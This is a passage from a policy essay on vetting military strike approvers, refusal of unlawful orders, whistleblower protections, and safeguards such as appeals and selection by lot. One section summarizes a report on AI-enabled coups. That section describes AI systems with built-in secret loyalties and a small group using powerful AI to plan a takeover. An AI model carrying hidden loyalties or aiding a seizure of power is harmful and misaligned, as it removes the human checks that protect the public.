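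The formula's most important assumption is that the five approvers decide independently, but they may have trained together, read the same file and heard the same legal advice. If they thought so much alike that either all five would refuse or none would, the chance of a refusal before any screening would be 10 percent, the same as for one person. For real groups, the chance is probably between 10 and 41 percent. The order in which they decide also matters, because a captain who sees that a general has already approved a strike may put her own doubts aside.

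The second screen's errors must also be independent of the first's. If both screens are interviews with similar questions, a refuser who passed one will probably pass the other. In the extreme case, the second screen removes nobody and the figure stays at 13 percent.

The calculation also assumes that every potential refuser refuses when the order comes. If fear kept half of those remaining after one screen from refusing, the chance of a refusal would drop from 13 to about 7 percent.

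Finally, all five must see that the order is unlawful, and each must have a veto. American rules do not require five people to consent to a strike. If the commander alone decides, the chance of a refusal starts at 10 percent and falls to less than 3 percent after one screen.

### If someone else can say yes

All of this assumes that a refusal stops the strike. If the person giving the order can replace a refuser, the check almost disappears even without screening.

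Suppose one spare approver is waiting outside the room. The order then fails only if at least two of the six people would refuse, and the chance of that is 11 percent. With a second spare, it is less than 3 percent. A single willing substitute weakens the check slightly more than a screen that catches 80 percent of refusers. With five spares, the chance that the order fails is about 1 in 6,800, and with an unlimited supply of substitutes it is zero.

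In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities removed him and later imprisoned him. His soldiers entered the city under other officers, and his brave refusal made no visible difference to the outcome.

A refusal is more effective when time is short or the refuser has something nobody else can supply. In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), a history of Israel's targeted killings, Ronen Bergman describes a young Unit 8200 officer who in 2003 had to report when people were inside a building in Gaza so that aircraft could bomb it. He believed the aim was to kill whoever was there, so he withheld the information. The strike did not go ahead because his commanders could not replace him while the aircraft were waiting. The army later removed him from his post.

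An officer who refuses an order may slow things down even if the commander replaces them at once, because the commander has to explain the change to the replacement, who then knows that someone else refused. But a planner could avoid this delay by keeping a few reliable substitutes on call, which would look like ordinary good management.

Software may be the surest substitute. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which by some measures could find and attack a target by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision. That operator has a veto because the company and the military chose to include one, and if they chose otherwise, there would be no operator to screen.

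An approver's consent can also cover more than it appears to. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, they carry out several attacks other than the one the approver agreed to. A refuser would have had to object before anyone knew what those attacks would be.

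### Why wasteful screening suits a few posts

The screen in the example rejects 180 out of every 900 people who would have obeyed. False positives on that scale made screening look foolish in the last section's polygraph example, but they hardly matter to an official filling five posts. Even with two screens, the official has to consider only about nine candidates, about four more than without any screening.

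The official could even reject 99 percent of all candidates on the slightest suspicion. Filling five posts would then take 500 candidates, and any large military has 500 suitable officers. Filling an army of 500,000 soldiers with the same screen would take 50 million candidates. Even with the two milder screens, the army would need about 862,000 candidates and would have to turn away more than 360,000 of them, most of whom would be willing to follow orders.

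Mass armies therefore have to accept potential refusers. Even after two screens, an army of 500,000 would still contain about 3,400 people who would refuse. If an operation needed the cooperation of 100 of its soldiers, and each could stop it, the chance that at least one would refuse is 50 percent. With five people, the chance is 3 percent.

An honest government that feared one unstable or bribed approver would also have reason to screen this wastefully. Outsiders might not be able to tell its selection process from that of a leader who wanted obedience, because both would choose a few people from a long list and explain little about why the others failed.

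### Refusal as a limit on seizing power

People who value potential refusers are often thinking about coups as well as unlawful strikes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions. These people can refuse, which spreads power through society and makes it risky to attempt a coup.

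Advanced AI could end a leader's dependence on people who might refuse orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, and they obey the leader, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The paper warns that AI systems could be openly loyal to one person, or that someone could build secret loyalties into them during development. It also warns that a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover.

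Screening could bring some of the same danger much sooner. A leader without machines that have built-in loyalty might need only ordinary automated weapons and a few loyal people in the approval positions. Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation the leader needs, and a loyalty filter makes those few more likely to cooperate. Automation alone is less dangerous, because five approvers chosen for their judgment might well refuse to turn drones on a parliament.

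The argument has some historical support. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

One objection is that refusal is too rare to rely on, and Milgram's experiments and the killings at Józefów support it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh gives another reason for doubt in *Seizing Power* (2014), arguing that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side that everyone else is joining, to avoid fighting each other. On that view, the Alpha officers may have been judging who would win as much as what was right.

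The objection is a good reason not to depend on one brave person, but it is weaker against the general argument. A leader planning a coup cannot know in advance who will refuse, and that uncertainty may be enough to prevent an attempt. If Singh is right, the first few refusals also matter disproportionately, since they can convince everyone else that the coup is failing. Screening out potential refusers would reduce both the number of refusals and the leader's uncertainty.

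The more serious objection is that refusers can block lawful orders. When any one of five approvers can stop a crime by refusing, any one of them can also stop a lawful strike by mistake. If each independently refused 1 percent of lawful strikes in error, together they would block almost 5 percent, or 49 strikes on a day with 1,000, like the first day of the Iran war. Some of those strikes could go ahead an hour later, after somebody had explained the evidence. Others might have been the only chance to destroy a missile before launch. When missiles are incoming, there may be no time for anyone to approve each shot, which is why the Pentagon's directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review if an operator supervises them.

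Refusers may also be wrong about the law, or may use it as an excuse. Voters would have good reason to object if five unelected officers could end a war by refusing consent. Giving one of five people a veto makes sense for an order to fire on a crowd of protesters, where wrongly approving the order is much worse than wrongly refusing it, but it makes far less sense for every strike on an enemy radar.

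Refusal can help a coup or help defeat one. In March 1920, right-wing troops marched on Berlin to install an official named Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. General Hans von Seeckt and most of the other senior officers refused to send the army against them, and the elected government fled. Many civil servants then refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. A screen that rejected people for being willing to refuse would have rejected all of these officers and civil servants, without showing the government which of them would defend it.

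## What rules would keep vetting a safeguard?

A vetting criterion works at least partly as a loyalty filter, whatever its intended purpose, if it would reject an officer who promptly obeys every lawful order and refuses only unlawful ones. A criterion this officer would pass may still be unfair or useless, but it does not remove people for being willing to refuse a crime. No real officer is this good at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones, but the standard is fair because American military rules already require troops to refuse clearly illegal orders and obey the rest.

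The Personnel Reliability Program requires a "positive attitude," and whether someone has one depends on how their commander interprets the phrase. The Department of Defense could solve this by specifying the behavior it wants.

A commander could also reject her for "loss of confidence," and that ground is harder to fix. The department could require that the loss of confidence result from specified conduct, but then the conduct would be the real ground and the phrase would be unnecessary.

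She could not honestly promise to carry out any authenticated order. In Captain Tilley's case, the Claims Court (1989) described an authentic launch order as one that comes from the designated commander through established procedures. A criminal order can meet that description. She could sign the promise if it covered only lawful orders. This change would weaken deterrence very little, because an officer in a launch capsule seldom knows enough to overcome the presumption that an order is lawful.

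A drug test gives the same result whatever a candidate thinks about orders, so one who asks about the law can still pass. But the PRP's drug rules leave some room for judgment. Cannabis use before joining does not necessarily disqualify a candidate, and the certifying official consults medical staff and then decides how much it matters. An official could overlook it in an agreeable candidate and hold it against one who asks about the law. Even good criteria therefore need rules about who applies them and who checks the decisions.

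### Closed lists and outside screeners

Under a closed list, officials could remove someone only for conduct or conditions named in the rules, such as a failed drug test, a threat of violence, a hidden payment from abroad or a clinician's diagnosis. Most conditions that require decertification under the PRP already work this way.

Nobody can list every warning sign, so the Pentagon could let commanders keep suspending people from the Personnel Reliability Program on suspicion and require a listed ground only for permanent removal.

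A commander could evade a closed list in two ways. One is to suspend a doubter instead of decertifying them, since a PRP suspension can last a year, which is longer than many military operations. The other is to find a listed offense, such as "a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations," which already counts against people in the PRP. The job has so many rules that almost anyone has broken some. When the Air Force found that about half the launch officers at Malmstrom were implicated in cheating, a commander could have removed one doubter by enforcing the rule strictly against that person. Only a comparison with how the commander treated everyone else would have revealed the selective enforcement.

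Someone outside the unit would be better placed to make that comparison. The Department of Defense calls the PRP "the commander's program" and makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding who is fit. That makes sense because commanders see their people every day and take the blame if something goes wrong. But they also give or pass on the orders that someone might refuse. A fairer system would let the commander suspend people but leave removal to an adjudicator from another organization, as already happens with clearances. The adjudicator would be slower and know the person less well.

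Separating screeners from people with an interest in the result is difficult, as a British case shows. In 2017 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees surveillance by the intelligence services, offered Eric Kind, a former deputy director of the campaign group Privacy International, a job as its first head of investigations. Computer Weekly's *Surveillance expert 'unfairly' refused job at intelligence regulator after MI5 intervened* reports that a vetting officer recommended clearing him and noted that his civil liberties background was "precisely the reason he has been employed". MI5, one of the services he would have investigated, then wrote that he was "insufficiently deferential to the sanctity of confidentiality", and the Home Office refused him clearance.

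MI5 had some reason to worry. Kind had worked with WikiLeaks on a release of documents about companies selling surveillance technology, and he told the vetting officers that Edward Snowden's leaks had "radicalised" him. He also said he had cut his ties with WikiLeaks and now viewed the agencies more favorably. But when Kind asked the officials to reconsider, they planned to agree their questions with MI5 first. In March 2021 two judges found that the officials had "effectively prejudged" the outcome, and that they could have told Kind what the concerns were without endangering national security. If a screener takes evidence from an organization with an interest in the result, the candidate should normally get a chance to answer it.

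### What a British appeal adds

Written reasons commit an official to an explanation, and an outside appeal lets someone else test it. Britain has had an independent body for such appeals, the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, since 1997. Its *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* (2024) provide for a chair and deputies who are retired senior judges, along with nine lay members. The panel hears appeals from civil servants, police, members of the armed forces and contractors who have lost an appeal inside their own organization. It can only give advice, but it says organizations "invariably" follow its recommendations.

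The Security Vetting Appeals Panel's *The Role and Jurisdiction of the Panel* (2024) divides each case into facts and risk. The organization must support its facts with reasonably credible evidence, and more serious allegations require stronger evidence. For example, it must produce credible evidence that someone lied before it can argue that they might lie again. It usually can't rely on material it refuses to show the panel.

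Once the facts are established, the organization decides whether the risk is acceptable. The panel will recommend setting that judgment aside only if no reasonable person could have reached it, or if the organization considered irrelevant factors or ignored relevant ones. The worry behind the US Supreme Court's *Egan* decision was that outsiders lack the expertise to predict who will betray secrets. This rule is a sensible answer because the panel leaves most of the prediction to the experts but checks what they based it on.

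It would help someone whose commander had made up or exaggerated an incident. It would do less for Elena, the hypothetical analyst who declined to prepare target files, because she admits that she refused. Her case would depend on whether a good-faith refusal is relevant to risk. If the vetting rules treated it as irrelevant, the panel could object to an organization that counted it against her. Without such a rule, she would have to show that the decision was unreasonable.

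The panel also has large gaps. Intelligence agency staff have separate arrangements, and most job applicants have no right of appeal, which is why Kind had to go to court. By 2024 the panel had special arrangements for applicants to some of the bodies that oversee the agencies. Its chair that year, Sir Adrian Fulford, had invited Kind to apply when he was commissioner. The panel does not handle performance or discipline, so a manager could avoid it by moving someone to another job without changing their clearance. A prime minister could also weaken the panel by appointing weaker members.

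### Major Pfaff and the duty to find other work

Captain Tilley won because an Air Force regulation required commanders to reassign or retrain people who failed to qualify for nuclear duty. Germany's Federal Administrative Court went further in its 2005 decision in the case of Major Florian Pfaff.

In April 2003 Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he thought the invasion of Iraq was illegal and feared that the program could support it. The legal scholar Timo Hebeler describes in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten* how Pfaff had taken his doubts to a chaplain, an army doctor, parliament's commissioner for the armed forces and his own superior. He also asked a military hospital to check his mental health. His superior could not rule out that the software would help the war, but refused to discuss whether the war was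 legal and did not withdraw the order.

A military court demoted Pfaff to captain for disobedience. He appealed, and in June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. According to Hebeler, this was the first time a court had accepted that an order might not bind a soldier if it conflicted with his freedom of conscience, which the German constitution guarantees. Baudisch (2006) explains in *Germany v. N* that the army should have offered him other tasks, unconnected with a war he reasonably believed to be illegal.

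The court ruled that soldiers must raise a conflict of conscience promptly, rather than save it for the worst possible moment, and must show that it is serious and goes deeper than disliking an order. It also ruled that superiors must take the objection seriously and give the soldier as much of the relevant information as possible. Pfaff's superiors had said they were not competent to discuss international law, but the court found that doing so was part of their job.

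Some German commentators feared that the ruling let soldiers refuse anything they disliked. Hebeler thinks they misread it, because the standard of proof is demanding and Pfaff won largely because of bad personnel management. Apparently nobody had checked whether he could do something else. Hebeler also criticizes the judges for spending almost 30 of the ruling's 126 pages on the legality of the Iraq war, since the relevant question was whether Pfaff sincerely believed the war was wrong.

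The defense ministry did not welcome the ruling. *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, reports that the ministry issued internal guidance on minimizing the effect of such refusals on military readiness while still respecting freedom of conscience. The court has not protected every refusal. In March 2025 it upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders on COVID-19 vaccination (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis*, 2025).

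A large army can easily reassign people without penalty, but some might invent doubts to escape an unpleasant posting. Tilley had tried to avoid missile duty before he reported any doubts, so a suspicious commander could have accused him of this. A requirement like Germany's, that the soldier show serious conflict, helps to catch invented doubts. A commander could also evade the rule while appearing to follow it, by letting the objector keep the same rank but assigning a job that never leads to promotion.

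More importantly, reassignment protects the objector but does not preserve the check on unlawful orders. The German army was free to give Pfaff's work to somebody else. That is reasonable when the work may well be lawful, and the court never decided whether the order to Pfaff was illegal in itself. But a major in an approval position who says she would refuse an unlawful strike has only described her duty, and she should keep that position.

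### American whistleblower protection and its record

Until 2012, people who lost their clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing had no real way to get help, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD's Two-Track System for Resolving Whistleblower Reprisal and Why It Isn't Working* (2018). In October 2012, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19. It bars agencies from taking any action against someone's access to classified information in reprisal for a protected disclosure, as *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* explains. In 2014, Congress added similar protection to the law in 50 U.S.C. 3341(j).

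A protected disclosure is a lawful report of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law, to someone entitled to receive it. According to the amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Security clearances*, since 2022 the recipient can be the employee's direct supervisor, and the report can concern ordinary mismanagement rather than only "gross mismanagement".

The law protects people who report wrongdoing but does not mention those who refuse to take part in it, which is the main problem for a potential refuser. If Elena emailed her supervisor that a strike would be illegal, the email could be a protected disclosure. But if she also declined to prepare the target file, the agency could say it acted against her clearance because of the refusal, not the email. Another law protects most federal civilian employees from being fired or demoted for refusing an order that would require them to break the law.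 Congress could extend the same protection to clearances.

The process is also slow. If an agency suspends an employee's clearance without revoking it, the employee must wait a year before appealing. An inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, then normally has 180 days to establish the facts. If the employee loses the appeal, a panel of three inspectors general may review the case. The panel has 270 days and, under the U.S. Code section *Inspector General external review panel*, can only recommend a remedy. The agency head then has 90 days to respond. These periods add up to about two and a half years, not counting the time the agency takes to decide the appeal.

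The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024) found that over five years, the FBI had suspended the clearances of 106 employees for six months or more. On average, 527 days passed before the bureau made a decision or the employee left. The FBI normally suspends such employees without pay, and few people can wait that long. The inspector general warned that managers could misuse the process to push someone into resigning.

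The law requires agencies to let people who allege reprisal keep their employment status where practicable. The Drug Enforcement Administration pointed out that employees on unpaid suspension are still government employees, which is technically true, but they have no salary to live on. The Justice Department also had no procedure for appealing a suspension of more than a year, even though the law required one. It accepted the inspector general's recommendations and changed its policy in July 2024, but GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) found that more changes were needed to ensure that people who proved retaliation got a remedy.

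The few available figures on the outcomes of reprisal complaints are discouraging. Staff of the intelligence community's inspector general examined 190 complaints at six agencies, but their office shelved the report before they finished it. The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that the agencies had found for the whistleblower only once, after 742 days. *National Security Whistleblowers*, on the advocacy site Whistleblowers Blog, reports that the agencies had investigated 61 of the complaints and called 57 unsubstantiated.

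Those complaints date from 2010 to 2016, so some are older than the directive, and they cover every kind of reprisal, not just lost clearances. Many may have had no merit, but a system that investigates only a third of its complaints can't show that the rest were baseless. GAO found just four complaints of retaliatory clearance decisions at the FBI between 2018 and 2023. Retaliation may have been rare, or employees may not have known they could complain, since the mandatory training did not mention this kind of review.

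The external panel has worked at least once. Government Executive's *Intel Community Watchdog Reports Steady Rise in Whistleblower Activity* (2017) reports that a National Security Agency employee complained of retaliation by the agency's inspector general after the employee reported wasteful spending on conferences. Three outside inspectors general backed the employee, and the agency's inspector general lost his post. Inspectors general would need much more courage to back someone who objected to a strike the president wanted than they needed in this spending case, particularly since presidents can fire many of them.

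### Publishing the numbers

Regular statistics would make a purge harder to hide. The Air Force forced out 49 missile officers over moral doubts, and the public learned this only because an assistant secretary used the figure to defend Tilley's discharge. The Claims Court said his statement appeared to be the first written record of the policy.

Units that run the PRP already report to the Pentagon each year how many people they decertified and why. The Pentagon could publish the totals and add separate lines for attitude, loss of confidence and removals that followed a legal or moral objection. It would also have to count transfers, or commanders would transfer people instead of decertifying them.

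Publication is risky when the group is small. If one of five approvers loses a post, a table reveals who it was and perhaps why, which a foreign intelligence service may find useful. For such posts, a confidential report to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces would be safer, though it would depend on members of Congress reading it and caring. Commanders could still give a false reason, so statistics work best when an independent auditor can sample cases and interview the people who left.

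### Drawing approvers by lot

An official who can't choose who approves strikes has less to gain from knowing who the doubters are. Under assignment by lot, everyone who met published standards would enter a pool, and a random draw would decide who approved each strike. Courts have long drawn jurors this way, and in 2022 Congress told the armed forces to select court-martial members at random from qualified personnel, as far as practicable.

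Suppose that 5 of 50 qualified officers would refuse a plainly unlawful strike, and that five officers drawn from the pool must all consent. The chance that the draw includes at least one of the refusers is

1 − (45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41)/(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 42%

An official who knew who the refusers were and could choose the five panel members by hand would reduce this to zero. To get the same result from a lottery, the official would have to remove all five refusers from the pool, which would be much easier to notice than leaving them off one panel.

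Drawing a new panel for each strike adds a great deal of protection. A permanent panel that approves one unlawful strike will probably approve the next nine. With new panels, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 0.4 percent. This assumes that the refusers recognize the strikes as unlawful and are not removed from the pool for refusing once.

The lottery would be expensive, because the military would have to train and clear 50 people where five might have been enough. Teams that work together every day may also spot errors that strangers miss. An official could evade the lottery by writing narrow qualifications, such as experience in a unit known for never objecting. The most serious problem is that an official might be able to replace the whole panel after each refusal. With five draws, the strike would fail only if every panel included a refuser, and the chance of that is 1.4 percent.

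### When an approver says no

A lottery therefore needs some limit on replacing people who refuse. American juries are a partial model. During deliberations, a federal judge can remove a juror who falls ill or will not follow the law, but not one who refuses to convict because the evidence seems weak.

A complete ban on replacing an approver would make each refusal final, even when the officer was mistaken and the attack was lawful. A milder rule would pause the strike until a lawyer outside the command had reviewed the objection. Nobody could carry out the order unless the lawyer found it lawful. If the lawyer did, the commander could replace the approver with someone who would see the objection and the lawyer's answer.

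Even the milder rule would sometimes lead to deaths, because some targets would be gone before commanders could consult a lawyer. Any workable rule needs an exception for emergencies, which commanders would be tempted to use too often. They should have to record why they used it, and someone outside the command should check those records.

A commander could also cancel the strike and send a nearly identical order to different approvers the next day, so the rule would have to cover the target and the legal question as well as the order's number. Approvers would need protection from removal for some time after a refusal, except for a listed reason. None of these rules would help if the military replaced the approvers with software.

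### Saboteurs and elected governments

The strongest objection to these rules is that they could protect saboteurs and let unelected officers overrule an elected government. An approver who opposed a war could call every strike unlawful and would be hard to remove under the rules. Several such approvers could obstruct a policy that voters had chosen.

A secret saboteur would gain little from rules that protect open objections, because objecting attracts attention. Spying, lying and tampering would be on the closed list. The Claims Court also let the Air Force discharge an officer who voices moral doubts to disrupt the program. The hard case is someone who objects openly, constantly and perhaps sincerely. A record of how outside lawyers had judged past objections would help decide it. An approver whose objections almost always failed would have shown poor judgment, which is a fair reason for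 removal. The imaginary officer who refuses only unlawful orders would not be at risk of removal on this ground, as long as the lawyers were honest.

That condition is difficult to meet. The government's own lawyers may share the president's view of the law, for example on the boat strikes, and if they have the last word, a refusal will often achieve only a delay and a written record. Giving an independent judge the last word would let another unelected official decide about the use of force. For most strikes abroad, the delay and the record may be all that a democracy should want from an approver. The case for a judge is much better when the force is against the country's own citizens.

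The rest of the objection is weaker than it seems. The rules would not protect anyone from a court-martial for refusing a lawful order, and refusing an unlawful one takes away no power that voters gave the president. The rules would stop a government from choosing approvers for their expected compliance. *Egan* left Congress free to provide for more review of clearance decisions, and if Congress passed these rules, an approver who used them would be following a law made by elected representatives. A president might still argue that Congress can't limit control over the armed forces in this way, and the courts would have to decide.
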